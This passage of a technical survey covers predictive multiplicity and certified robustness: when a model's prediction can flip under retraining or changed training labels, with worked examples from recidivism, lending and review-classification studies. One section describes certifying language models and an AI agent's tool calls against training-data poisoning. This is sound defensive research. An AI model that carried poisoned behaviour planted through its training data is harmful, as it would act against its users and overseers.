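To find the range, they choose a probability p below f's and fit the model with the lowest loss among those that give x a probability of at most p. They repeat this for a grid of values on both sides of f's prediction and keep the models whose loss is within the tolerance. Logistic regression needs no integer program for this. Limiting the probability to at most p is the same as limiting the score w·x to at most a fixed number, and the loss is convex, so ordinary optimisation finds the best model.

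One such fit is enough to determine whether x can flip. Say f gives x a probability of 0.8. If the lowest-loss model that gives x at most 0.5 has a loss above the tolerance, every logistic regression within the tolerance keeps f's label. But the tolerance applies to the loss, and a model whose loss exceeds it can still get as many labels right as f.

### Agreement with the best possible classifier

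A model's training error is only an estimate, from a sample, of its error on the whole population. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener turned the forced contradiction into a statistical test that allows for this sampling error. Their method is a selective classifier, which may abstain instead of giving a label.

1. Find the classifier f in the chosen class with the fewest training errors.
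2. Find the classifier with the fewest training errors among those that contradict f on x.
3. Subtract the first training error rate from the second. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the difference the disbelief index of x.
4. Give f's label if the index exceeds a threshold, and abstain otherwise.

The threshold is 2σ, where

σ = 2 √[(2d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ)) / m].

Here m is the number of training examples and δ sets the acceptable risk of failure. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the class is, and for linear classifiers it is the number of features plus one. With high probability, the training error and the true error of every classifier in the class differ by at most σ.

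In the full version of the theory, *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015) proves that whenever the method gives a label, f*, the classifier in the class with the lowest true error, agrees with it. The training error of f* is at most σ above its true error. The true error of f* is no higher than that of f, which is at most σ above f's training error. So the training error of f* is at most 2σ above f's. If every classifier that contradicts f on x has a training error more than 2σ above f's, then f* must agree with f on x.

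The same steps work for any classifier in the class whose true error is no higher than f's. So if g must be at least as accurate as f on the whole population, a label from this method rules out local disagreement on x within the class. If g can be slightly less accurate, we add the allowed increase in error to the threshold. The label can still be wrong, because even the best classifier in the class can misclassify x.

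The threshold can be too large for any prediction to meet. For COMPAS, with 4,304 training records, 18 features and δ = 0.05, it is 101 percentage points, and no error rate can rise by that much. For the largest recidivism dataset, it is 27 points. Half the labels in that dataset are positive, so a classifier that gives everyone the opposite of f's label on x is wrong about half the time. The baseline's error is 34.4%, so no index can exceed 15.6 points, and the method would abstain on everyone.

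Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, derived a tighter threshold that shrinks as f's training error falls. For the largest recidivism dataset, the threshold is 17 points, still slightly too high to certify anyone's prediction. It would be about 4 points if f had made no training errors. This guarantee is therefore most useful for large datasets with little noise.

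Gelbhart and El-Yaniv also proved a limit on how often their method abstains. The limit depends on the disagreement coefficient, which is close to a ratio of ambiguity to discrepancy. For all the models that differ from the best one on at most a share r of inputs, the ratio is the share of inputs on which at least one of them differs from the best, divided by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all r. It is 2 for classifiers that apply a single cutoff to one number, because the cutoff can move up or down. If the coefficient grows slowly enough, the limit falls, as data accumulate, to roughly the best classifier's error rate times a logarithmic factor, which could still be a large share of cases on a noisy problem.

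Computing the index exactly is also hard, because no efficient method is known for finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on noisy data. Wiener and El-Yaniv approximate it by adding x to the training data with the reversed label, giving it ten times the total weight of the other examples, and training an SVM. This is the same as the first procedure of Reingold and colleagues with a very large number of copies of x. To reduce noise, Wiener and El-Yaniv repeat the calculation on 11 random resamples of the training data and take the median.

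The approximation cannot prove that a prediction will not flip, but it is a good measure of confidence. On six medical datasets, Wiener and El-Yaniv trained linear SVMs on 100 examples at a time and let them abstain on the test cases with the lowest index. On five of the six, this left fewer errors than the usual practice of abstaining near the decision boundary. On the Pima diabetes data, the error never fell below 8% with the usual practice, but with the index it fell to zero as abstentions increased. The two measures differ because the index is high where training examples are dense, since forcing the wrong label on x there also changes the labels of many neighbours.

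Anyone with many cases to check may prefer an approximation that takes less computation, from *Derivative free optimization via repeated classification* (Hashimoto, Yadlowsky and Duchi, 2018). The method fits a linear model many times with random weights on the training examples, exaggerates the differences between the fits, and gives a label only when all the fits agree. At δ = 0.05 the paper's theorem requires about 62 fits, which can be reused for every x. The theorem also assumes that the data follow the kind of model being fitted.

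### Changed labels in linear regression

When the training data may change, a proof has to cover a vast number of possible datasets. Linear regression makes this easy if only the labels change. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, use least squares with labels of +1 and −1. The score of x is

xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ,

where X holds the training inputs and y the labels. The weights zᵢ depend on x and the training inputs but not on any label. Reversing label i therefore changes the score by exactly −2zᵢyᵢ, whatever happens to the other labels. The smallest set of label changes that flips the prediction consists of the labels with the largest effects in the right direction.

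This example uses a regression with one feature, no intercept, and five training examples with the feature values below. The squares of these values add up to 100, so for a test instance with the value 5, each zᵢ is the training value times 5/100.

| Training value | Label | zᵢ | Contribution to the score | Change in score if the label is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | + | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.70 |
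| 5 | + | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| −4 | − | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 3 | + | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| 1 | − | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 |

The score is 0.90, so the prediction is positive. Changing one label can lower the score by at most 0.70, to 0.20, so no single label change can flip the prediction. Reversing the top two labels lowers the score to −0.30, which does flip it.

Influence-based searches have to estimate the effects of changes to the training data, but here the effects are exact and add up. So if the k changes with the largest effects don't flip the prediction, no other k changes will.

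Meyer and colleagues applied this to three tasks: predicting whether a person in Wisconsin earns more than $50,000, whether a lender approved a mortgage, and whether a handwritten digit is a 1 or a 7. The table gives the share of test predictions that cannot flip, no matter which labels change.

| Labels open to change | Income | Mortgages | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.1% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
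| 0.5% | 67.8% | 79.4% | 93.1% |
| 1% | 50.7% | 61.3% | 84.4% |
| 2% | 23.3% | 33.7% | 60.8% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 13.1% |

With 1% of labels open to change, the other 49.3% of income predictions can definitely flip. Meyer and colleagues did not require the retrained model to be accurate, so 49.3% is an upper limit on the share that relabelling 1% of the data could flip while keeping test accuracy. The guarantee doesn't cover adding x to the training set, because that changes the inputs.

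The result depends heavily on which labels might plausibly be wrong. When 12% of all income labels could change, every prediction could flip. When Meyer and colleagues allowed changes only from low to high income for Black people, more than 95% of predictions were safe from flipping, but fewer than 2% of the records belonged to Black people, so few labels could change. When they allowed changes only from high to low income for white people, who made up over 80% of the records, more than 60% of predictions were safe. In four of the five states they studied, a larger share of predictions was safe for men than for women, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

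Stronger regularisation makes predictions safer but lowers accuracy somewhat. Checking 1,000 income predictions takes about 37 seconds. For larger numbers, Meyer and colleagues use a shortcut that calculates the range each model weight can take and checks every prediction against those ranges. It checked 10,000 predictions in 31 seconds, compared with 384 seconds for the exact method. The shortcut can prove that a prediction is safe but not that it can flip, because the ranges include combinations of weights that no relabelled dataset would produce. With 2% of labels open to change, the exact method in some cases proved 80% of predictions safe when the shortcut proved none.

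*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* extends the idea to very wide neural networks, which behave like SVMs with a particular measure of similarity between inputs. If the SVM's limit on each training example's influence is low enough, every example reaches that limit whatever the labels are. The score is then proportional to the sum of the training labels, each multiplied by that example's similarity to x, so changing the labels with the largest effects first again gives an exact answer. An earlier exact method, from 2025, could handle only a few hundred training examples. The new method certified some correct predictions on CIFAR-10 even when 1,000 labels, or 2% of the training set, could be changed.

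This certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks, although the approximation improves as a real network gets wider. The network for CIFAR-10 also had no nonlinear step between its layers, so it was in effect a linear classifier on top of features that another model had learned from unlabelled images. The result is therefore closer to linear regression than the term "neural network" suggests.

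### Changed examples and voting models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a vote among separately trained models, which gives a guarantee that works for ordinary neural networks and for any kind of change to an example.

1. Assign each training example to one of several parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, they added up the pixel values and used the remainder after dividing by the number of parts.
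2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of examples, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Let every model vote on x, and give x the label with the most votes.

Adding or removing an example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote 36 to 14. At worst, each changed vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap of 22 by 2, so 11 changes produce a tie at 25 each. The prediction survives 11 changes if ties go to the original winner and 10 if they go to the runner-up.

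Replacing or relabelling an example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may go into another. The 36–14 vote is therefore safe against only five relabelled examples. Levine and Feizi's variant for label changes assigns examples to parts without using their labels, so relabelling an example affects only one vote. The prediction then survives 11 relabelled examples, or 10 if ties go to the runner-up.

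Adding x with the opposite label was often enough to flip a single SVM's prediction, but it would change at most one of the 50 votes. The guarantee doesn't cover discarding half the data, because that involves hundreds of changes. It also doesn't cover a new random seed or a different learning algorithm.

Voting lowers accuracy because each model trains on only a small part of the data. Splitting the data into more parts leaves fewer examples for each model, but a stronger guarantee requires it, since a vote among k models can protect a prediction against at most k/2 changes. In 2020, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on the harder CIFAR-10. The figures for label changes were higher, over 600 on MNIST and over 300 on CIFAR-10, because every model could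 learn from all the images and only the labels had to be divided among the models.

Dividing the data reduces accuracy especially sharply for graph neural networks, which classify items partly by the links between them, because it also cuts links. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), accuracy fell to just over 20% with 100 parts. Beyond about 30 parts, the vote was less accurate than a network that ignored the links. Predicting missing links and letting the models label further training data for each other generally restored accuracy to between 70% and 80% and strengthened the certificates. Small datasets still could not be divided into enough parts to give useful guarantees against changes to both labels and links.

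There may be no method with a much stronger guarantee than voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n examples to get x right, then no method trained on N examples can guarantee its prediction on x against more than about N/n changes. Voting can come close to that limit because N examples can be split among N/n models, giving each the n it needs. If the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

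A constant factor can still be large, and recent work has improved on the basic certificate, which assumes that one changed label is enough to flip any model's vote. *Exact Certification* instead uses the actual number of label changes needed to flip each model's vote. Suppose each of the 36 models on the winning side needs at least eight label changes to switch, and ties go to the original winner. Overturning the vote takes 12 switches, or at least 96 label changes, so the prediction is guaranteed to survive 95 changes instead of 11.

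With this method, the prediction for the median correctly classified CIFAR-10 image was guaranteed not to flip under up to 219 label changes with 10 parts, compared with 173 with 1,000 parts. On MNIST the medians were 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. Levine and Feizi had reached higher medians with other models, over 300 on CIFAR-10 and over 600 on MNIST, but these results show that a few robust models can give a better guarantee than a thousand fragile ones. In several tests a single model trained on all the data did better still. In telling 1s from 7s, about 80% of its predictions were still correct and certified at the number of label changes where the best vote could certify none.

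*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies voting to language models, with each model in the group voting on every token. A changed token alters the text that later votes depend on, so a token is safe only if the ones before it are too. The paper also distinguishes between proving that the text won't change at all and proving that a particular harmful text won't appear.

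A guarantee against one specific output can be much stronger than a guarantee against any change. Suppose 50 models cast 20 votes for "You", 18 for "To" and 12 for a word that would begin a harmful instruction. Two changed votes are enough to replace "You" with "To", which may not matter. The harmful word needs at least five changed votes just to tie for first place, with 17.

Ghitu and Wicker proved that altering up to 0.5% of the training data would not change an AI agent's tool calls in specific harmful ways. For a model trained on human preferences, they could prove that the first eight tokens of a response would stay the same. The main obstacle is the computation needed to run every model in the group for every token. Retraining only part of each model made this much faster but weakened the guarantees.

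## If almost any prediction can be flipped, what does a flip show?

A flip shows very little on its own. For any instance x, someone can make a model that contradicts f on x and is just as accurate, so such a model is no evidence that f is wrong about x, or even that x is a close call. A flip is informative only if there are limits on which models count or on how the training data may change. Knowing how frequently retrained models disagree about x is often more useful than knowing that one of them can disagree with f.

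### Accuracy rules out almost nothing

The simplest model that flips f's prediction for x is a copy of f with an exception for x. If x is one of the n test instances, the exception changes test accuracy by 1/n. The copy is more accurate than f if f was wrong about x. If f was right, adding a second exception for a test instance that f gets wrong restores the original accuracy. A new loan applicant is not in any test set, because nobody knows yet whether they will repay, so flipping the prediction for them doesn't change test accuracy.

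Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) write in *Model Multiplicity* that for any model a developer chooses and any person, there is an equally accurate model that reverses that person's prediction. They add in a footnote that this is true in theory, and that whether anyone could reasonably find the other model depends on the developer's choices and on the person.

Adding a fairness requirement does little to reduce disagreement between models. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) shows that for any data distribution, one can construct classifiers that meet strict limits on both error and unfairness and still have the highest possible ambiguity. More accurate models can also disagree. Black and colleagues prove that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, provided that outcomes are more predictable than coin flips, but real models are some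 way from that point. More flexible models often disagree more, because they are more sensitive to random choices in training. Even a model very close to the best predictor could make an exception for one person without noticeably changing its error.

Ordinary model development changes fewer predictions than this. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh et al., 2026) found that, depending on the dataset, between 4.6% and 48.5% of people received the opposite decision from at least one ordinary alternative model whose performance was within 1% of the reference model's.

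A flip alone does undermine one defence of a decision. If a lender uses f only because it is accurate, that reason supports an equally accurate g just as well, so it can't explain why f should decide the case. But this doesn't mean the applicant should get the loan. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that no one is entitled to have one model chosen over an equally accurate alternative. They accept this and add that accuracy doesn't require anyone to receive a particular prediction either.

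### Limiting which models count

If an applicant produces a copy of f that differs only in its decision about them, the lender can easily reply that nobody should make lending decisions that way. To give that reply consistently, the lender needs a rule about which models are acceptable, and accuracy can't be the only condition.

The simplest rule limits the class of models. A linear classifier can change one person's prediction only by changing the weight of some feature, which affects other people too. A flip within this class shows that a different weighting of the same features fits the data about as well and favours the other label. But this rule is justified only if there is a good reason to choose linear models. If no linear model flips an applicant's prediction but an equally accurate decision tree does, the lender needs a reason unrelated to this applicant for excluding the tree.

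Black and colleagues propose that developers write down such reasons in advance, in what they call a meta-rule. Their example for loans requires over 95% accuracy, features drawn only from a person's recent banking activity, and nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. The document should also record the time, money and data available, so that an outsider can judge whether the developer searched hard enough for alternatives. If g satisfies the meta-rule, the developer has no recorded reason to prefer f. However, many models may still meet the extra requirements. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites work showing that such requirements can't offset the flexibility of deep networks, and a proof that some multiplicity is inevitable with finite data.

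Another possible condition is that a model should treat similar cases alike. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* gives a score that can test this. For a set of models f₁, …, f_M, it is

c(x) = |f̄(x) − ½| − average of |fₖ(x) − fₖ(v)|,

where f̄(x) is the average probability that the models give x, and v is a copy of x with a small random change. The score is high when the average is far from the threshold and each model's prediction stays steady around x. Suppose that f gives a probability of 0.9 to x and to everything near it, while its doctored copy gives 0.1 to x alone. With each model taken as a set of one, f scores 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 and the copy scores 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The test assumes that inputs close to x really are alike in the ways that matter. This can fail for text, where adding the word "not" may reverse the meaning of a review.

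### Counting the changes to the training data

Counting changed training examples also excludes most contrived models, because g has to come from running f's learning algorithm on nearly the same data. But the count is only informative if x itself stays out of the training data, because adding x with the opposite label changes just one example, and doing so flipped more than half of the hotel review predictions.

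Even then, a small count has more than one explanation. Meyer and colleagues point out that some predictions will almost certainly depend on a few labels, since otherwise the model would be independent of its training data, which nobody wants. The dataset may also contain few cases like x. Suppose that five of 10,000 patient records involve a rare condition, and all five patients had the same diagnosis. Deleting those records might flip the prediction for a sixth patient with the condition, although they are the best evidence anyone has. The flip would be a reason for caution because it would show that there is little evidence, but the new model has even less evidence for its answer. The flip counts against f only if there is some independent reason to think that the five records are wrong.

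### Allowing only plausible errors

Meyer and colleagues build that reason into their method. They start by describing every dataset that might have resulted without the suspected errors. If a scale is accurate to 5 grams, every recorded weight may change by up to 5 grams. If a check of some emails suggests that 2% have the wrong label, up to 2% of the labels may change. If a survey may have missed 20 members of a minority, the dataset may gain up to 20 records.

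In their example, a company trains a model on its employees' pay to set new staff's salaries. The model proposes $73,000 for one person. If discrimination may have lowered each woman's pay by up to $10,000, models trained on the possible corrected datasets propose between $68,000 and $83,000 for that person. A flip of this kind is a serious reason to doubt the prediction, because it comes from an error that people already suspected.

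The result depends on how people describe the error. A pay gap could mean that women earn too little or that men earn too much, and raising women's pay in the data gives different datasets from lowering men's. Meyer and colleagues say that any such choice is a normative judgment, and recommend making it with people who know the field.

Their method also looks for the most damaging errors that the description allows, and real errors rarely combine in that way. Least squares shows how much this matters. The score of x is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights zᵢ whose squares add up to the leverage h of x. If each label independently has a probability p of being reversed, the new score has

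mean (1 − 2p)s and standard deviation 2√(p(1 − p)h),

where s is the original score. Take 1,000 training examples, a leverage of 0.05, a score of 0.3 and an error rate of 1%, so that about ten labels change. The new score averages 0.294 with a standard deviation of 0.045, and it would have to fall by more than six standard deviations to flip the prediction. But if someone picks the ten labels with the largest effects, the score falls by about 0.38, assuming that the effects roughly follow a bell curve, and the prediction flips.

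So a prediction can fail the worst-case test even though random errors at the same rate would almost certainly not flip it. Systematic errors such as pay discrimination fall between these extremes, because they push many labels in the same direction.

### How often do retrained models disagree?

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) treats arbitrariness as a matter of variance, meaning how much predictions change when training is repeated. Its measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two models give x the same label when the same procedure trains them on different samples of equal size. If a share q of such models labels x positive, self-consistency is

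q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q(1 − q),

which is 100% when all the models agree and 50% when they split evenly. For a finite set of K models, of which a label x positive and b label it negative, the probability that two different models agree is

1 − 2ab / (K(K − 1)).

Adding one contrived model has little effect on a prediction's self-consistency. If 77 models all agree about x and someone adds one that disagrees, x becomes flippable, but its self-consistency only falls from 100% to 97.4%.

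Measuring self-consistency requires deciding which models count as typical, and that choice can change the result. In the original definition, only the training sample varies, whereas *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes multiplicity as arbitrariness in selecting a model, which includes every choice a developer makes. Apicella and colleagues found that for neural networks, the source of randomness, such as starting weights or data order, also matters.

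Singh and Castillo applied the measure to recidivism in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They collected 78 simple scoring models whose training error was within one percentage point of the best they had found, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models drawn at random agreed on a person's label 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. For the other 30% or so, these figures imply an average self-consistency of about 70%, which corresponds to a 64-to-14 split among the models.

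Models this inaccurate could have disagreed far more. If r of the K models are wrong about a person, then r(K − r) pairs disagree, and the total is largest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone. Singh and Castillo started their search from models that were wrong about 35% of the test set. At that error rate, average self-consistency among 78 models could be as low as 54%. Self-consistency stayed high because the models mostly made the same mistakes, even though they gave the risk factors quite different weights. Nearly all the disagreement was about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements helped keep self-consistency high, since every model had to have similar error rates across groups and an additional risk factor could never lower a person's score.

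In this data, the meaning of a flip therefore depends on how much the 78 models already disagree about the person. If 14 models label someone differently from the other 64, disagreement is a normal result of building such models, whereas a model that flips a unanimous prediction would have to be unusual, although it might still exist. Singh and Castillo say that finding out whether an acceptable model can flip a particular person's prediction requires a separate search for that person, which they leave to future work.

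But agreement doesn't make a prediction correct. Singh and Castillo also tested a policy that labels someone a likely reoffender only if all 78 models do. Under it, 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend got that label. Every model was wrong about these people, so perfect self-consistency would have wrongly suggested that the predictions were reliable.

*Measuring consistency* deals with the same weakness in auditing, where a system decides which predictions to send to a human expert. The system can miss a wrong prediction or send the expert a correct one. In the experiments, which used sets of fine-tuned language models, every case with a consistency score below a cutoff went to the expert. This missed substantially fewer wrong predictions than auditing a single model, and moderately increased the number of cases for review. For some datasets the risk of missing an error came close to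 zero, and fairly small sets of models gave nearly the same results as much larger ones.

The paper assumes the expert always gives the right answer. That may be reasonable for some medical images, but unaided people do little better than chance on the hotel reviews. Sending people the doubtful reviews would help only if the model did even worse than they do on those reviews.

### What to do about predictions that flip

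Marx and colleagues want developers to measure and report predictive multiplicity when they build a model, as they already do with accuracy. People who know that good models disagree about their case can ask for a say in which model decides it, but at present they usually have no way of knowing. Black and colleagues note that US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a particular applicant, but that lenders have to justify how they make decisions only if their method disadvantages a protected group.

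Yang and colleagues propose that people should be able to contest the training examples responsible for a prediction. Their film review example supports this, because the one training review behind the mistake shared only a few words with it. Few cases will be so clear, because many flipping sets contain hundreds of examples, some of which will have wrong labels by chance. If 5% of all labels are wrong, a random set of 200 examples contains about ten errors, and correcting only those ten may not flip the prediction. A fairer test would be to have someone judge the examples without knowing whose case they affect, correct the faulty ones and retrain the model. If the prediction then flips, the person can argue that it depended on mistakes. Yang and colleagues also doubt that automated essay grading, their main example, is appropriate at all, and a successful challenge to a few training essays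 would not resolve that doubt.

Another response is to let the model abstain. Lockfisch and colleagues would automate only the cases on which equally good models largely agree and send the rest to experts. The experts' workload depends on how disagreement is defined. If a prediction counts as disputed whenever some change to 1% of the labels would flip it, experts would have to review about half of the income predictions that Meyer and colleagues studied. In the Catalan data, they would have to review about 30% of cases if all 78 models had to agree. If disagreement from any possible equally accurate model counts, they would have to review every case.

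Meyer and colleagues also suggest giving each person the most favourable outcome that any plausible dataset would produce. They recognise this is often impossible when resources are limited. If an employer has ten openings and 30 applicants whom at least one good model would select, 20 of them will still be turned down.

Risk assessment in prisons has no such fixed limit, and Singh and Castillo recommend giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns, based on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. On the test set, this lowered the share of non-reoffenders labelled as likely to reoffend from 43.0% for the models they started from to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. Since 29% of the people released reoffended, about 200 fewer people would be wrongly labelled high-risk, and about 77 more reoffenders would be labelled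 low-risk.

Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.2%, but this is weak evidence for the policy. More than half of the training examples were reoffenders, because nobody could yet confirm that recently released people had stayed out of prison. The models therefore overestimated risk, and raising the threshold for everyone might have improved accuracy by a similar amount.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* tries to remove the disagreement itself, and proposes three ways to do it:

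- Outlier correction reverses training labels that the models, on average, confidently contradict.
- Local patching looks at labelled cases similar to x. If a model's errors there mostly point in one direction, it shifts the model's prediction for x to compensate.
- Pairwise reconciliation takes the two models that differ most and finds the labelled cases where one gives a clearly higher probability than the other. It corrects whichever model has the worse record on those cases, then moves on to the next pair.

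Reconciliation often brought disagreement close to zero while accuracy remained competitive. Outlier correction did not reliably reduce disagreement on its own, and it could harm unusual people. For example, a borrower who repaid a loan when every model predicted default looks like an outlier, and reversing that label removes evidence that such borrowers exist. The paper acknowledges that reconciliation can't fix a bias that all the models share, because that bias doesn't make them disagree.

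It is also good to judge a model g that disagrees with f by comparing their records on the cases where they differ. If they differ on 40 labelled cases and g is right about 20 of them, g is a serious alternative to f. A model that differs from f only on x is the hardest to test, because there are no other disputed cases to compare and so no way to tell whether its answer on x deserves any weight.

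### Is arbitrariness wrong in itself?

Most of these proposals assume that people have a complaint if their outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of model. Creel and Hellman disagree. According to Black and colleagues' summary, they see arbitrariness as a problem only when many institutions use the same algorithm, so that anyone it rejects has nowhere else to go.

Suppose that half of all good models would refuse someone a loan. If five lenders choose their models independently, the chance that all five refuse is about 3%. If they all use the same model, the chance is 50%. In the first case, disagreement between models protects the applicant from being refused by every lender. Meyer and colleagues suspect that the second case may be common, because so much of machine learning relies on the same few benchmark datasets.

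The same facts can therefore support opposite conclusions. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three US credit bureaus. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale took this as a sign that many of the scores were arbitrary. On Creel and Hellman's view, these differences might help a consumer who can apply to a lender that uses a different bureau.

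Black and colleagues agree with the critics of arbitrariness. They argue that US credit laws exist partly to prevent careless or capricious decisions by private lenders, whether or not the applicant can go elsewhere. But they also worry about many decision-makers sharing one algorithm, and their advice on combining models depends on who is deciding. They say a government should use the majority vote of the acceptable models because it has a special duty to be consistent. Private lenders and employers should each pick one acceptable model at random and apply it to everyone, because if they all used the majority vote, the same people would be refused everywhere. For minor, repeated decisions such as which advert to show, picking a model at random each time may be fine.

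Creel and Hellman's argument offers little comfort to a prisoner in Catalonia, who can't ask a second prison service for another assessment.

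## Does the dissenting explanation help people decide?

On 20 difficult hotel reviews, people followed f's wrong predictions less often when they also saw a second model's reasons for the opposite label, and their accuracy did not drop significantly. But the second model disagreed with f on those reviews without anyone having flipped its predictions. A dissenting model made for each review is right only where f is wrong, about 12% of the time, so showing its explanation for every review could make people less accurate.

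### Do the reasons change when the label flips?

A dissenting explanation gives people something new to consider only if it highlights different words from f's explanation. Reingold and colleagues measured this with an overlap score. They took the k words with the largest weights in each explanation, whether those words counted for or against the label, and calculated

overlap = (words on both lists) / (words on at least one list).

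Suppose k is 4, and the lists are "luxury, treasure, Chicago, pool" for f and "Chicago, pool, carpet, smell" for g. The lists share two words and contain six different words in total, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33, even though half of each list is shared. With lists of 15 words, the length used in the user study, an overlap of 0.5 means ten shared words.

Here are the average overlaps for the two procedures that flip a chosen review. The last column converts each average into a number of shared words, assuming each list has 15 words.

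| How g was made | Overlap with f's explanation | Shared words out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, x added to 1,280 reviews | 0.756 | 12.9 |
| SVM, x added to 640 reviews | 0.464 | 9.5 |
| SVM, x added to 320 reviews | 0.352 | 7.8 |
| SVM, x added to 160 reviews | 0.275 | 6.5 |
| SVM, x added to 80 reviews | 0.227 | 5.6 |
| Network, fewer than 5 steps on x | 0.946 | 14.6 |
| Network, 5–10 steps | 0.878 | 14.0 |
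| Network, 10–15 steps | 0.786 | 13.2 |
| Network, 15–20 steps | 0.770 | 13.1 |
| Network, more than 20 steps | 0.782 | 13.2 |

The network's explanation hardly changes, which makes sense because training starts from f's weights and stops as soon as the label flips. The SVM's explanation changes much more, but this may be because the SVM was trained on only half the reviews, which would change the weights of many words even without x. To separate this effect from that of the flip, Reingold and colleagues would have to train on the same smaller sets without x and measure the overlap again, but they don't report doing so.

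They also compared LIME's explanations of f with explanations based directly on f's weights. The overlap was 0.56, which suggests how much to expect when the model doesn't change. Two ways of explaining the same model therefore differed almost as much as the explanations of f and of an SVM trained on half the data.

On the census data, the SVM's overlap rose from 0.749 to 0.978 as the training set shrank from 6,185 examples to 801, then fell to 0.709 with 401 examples. The network's overlap was 0.97 or higher for predictions that flipped within 20 steps and 0.61 for those that took longer. Shrinking the data therefore does not reliably produce a new set of reasons.

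Another weakness of the overlap score is that it doesn't depend on whether a word counts for or against the label. For example, a logistic model could score a review with four equally weighted words, where positive contributions point towards "deceptive" and negative ones towards "real". Training on this review alone lowers all four contributions by the same amount until their total is below zero.

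| Word | Contribution in f | Contribution in g |
|---|---|---|
| luxury | +0.90 | +0.79 |
| treasure | +0.50 | +0.39 |
| carpet | −0.40 | −0.51 |
| smell | −0.60 | −0.71 |
| Total | +0.40 | −0.04 |

The label flips from "deceptive" under f to "real" under g. "Luxury" and "smell" have the largest contributions in both models, so with k = 2 the overlap is 1. But in the user study, people who saw a dissenting explanation saw only the words that supported each model's label. Here they would see "luxury" and "treasure" for f and "carpet" and "smell" for g, with no word in common.

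Overlap can therefore be high even when the two displays are entirely different. But "carpet" and "smell" already counted against f's label within f, so the different display doesn't show that g contributed anything. A more useful measure would compare the words that support g's label with the words that f already counted against its own label. If they are nearly the same, LIME could have listed them without a second model.

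### The experiment with hotel reviews

Reingold and colleagues recruited participants online and asked each to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were real or deceptive. After excluding people who failed more than one attention check, they had 178 participants, about 45 in each of four conditions. Everyone saw the same reviews and the same predictions from f, a linear SVM. Everyone also received tips for spotting fake reviews and a warning that the AI was not always right.

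| Condition | What participants saw with each review |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | f's label |
| Single explanation | f's label and the words that supported it |
| Dissenting explanation | the same, then the opposite label from "another model" and the words that supported it |
| Pros and cons | f's label, with the words for and against it from f alone |

The hotel review task suited the experiment because it has an objective answer, people do worse at it than the model, and highlighted words can't prove the answer. Reingold and colleagues list seven tasks from earlier studies, and only this one met all their criteria.

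They chose 20 of the 32 test-set reviews on which f disagreed with a separately trained neural network, aiming for f to be right and wrong on a similar number. Of the 20, f was wrong on eight and the neural network was wrong on the other 12.

They had registered two hypotheses in advance:

- H1: a single explanation makes people more likely to agree with f when f is wrong.
- H2: compared with a single explanation, adding a dissenting explanation lowers overreliance without significantly lowering accuracy.

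The data did not support H1, as people who saw f's explanation did not follow its wrong predictions significantly more often than people who saw only its label. Later experiments found such an effect with explanations written by language models. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI's prediction more when it came with a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than when it came alone, but their accuracy did not change. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people on difficult factual questions. An explanation raised agreement with the model's correct answers from 67% to 78%, and with its wrong answers from 78% to 83%.

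The results supported H2. Overreliance was significantly lower with a dissenting explanation than with a single one (p < 0.001), and accuracy did not differ significantly. Overreliance was also lower than in the pros-and-cons condition (p = 0.009), where people also saw words for both labels, so the effect probably isn't just due to having more to read. Participants' trust in the AI, rated on a five-point scale, was lowest in the dissenting condition.

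The study had no condition in which people saw the second model's label without its explanation, so we can't tell whether the explanation lowered overreliance or the line "Another model predicts that this review is real" would have been enough. The comparison with pros and cons has the same problem, because only the dissenting condition included that line. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as finding that explanations can increase overreliance when added to a simple signal of disagreement, but the study had no condition that could show this.

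Some comments suggest that people did not weigh the two arguments closely. Many in the dissenting condition said they distrusted the AI, and a few said they went with whichever suggestion had more highlighting. One participant wrote that they consulted the AI briefly before relying on "my own determination".

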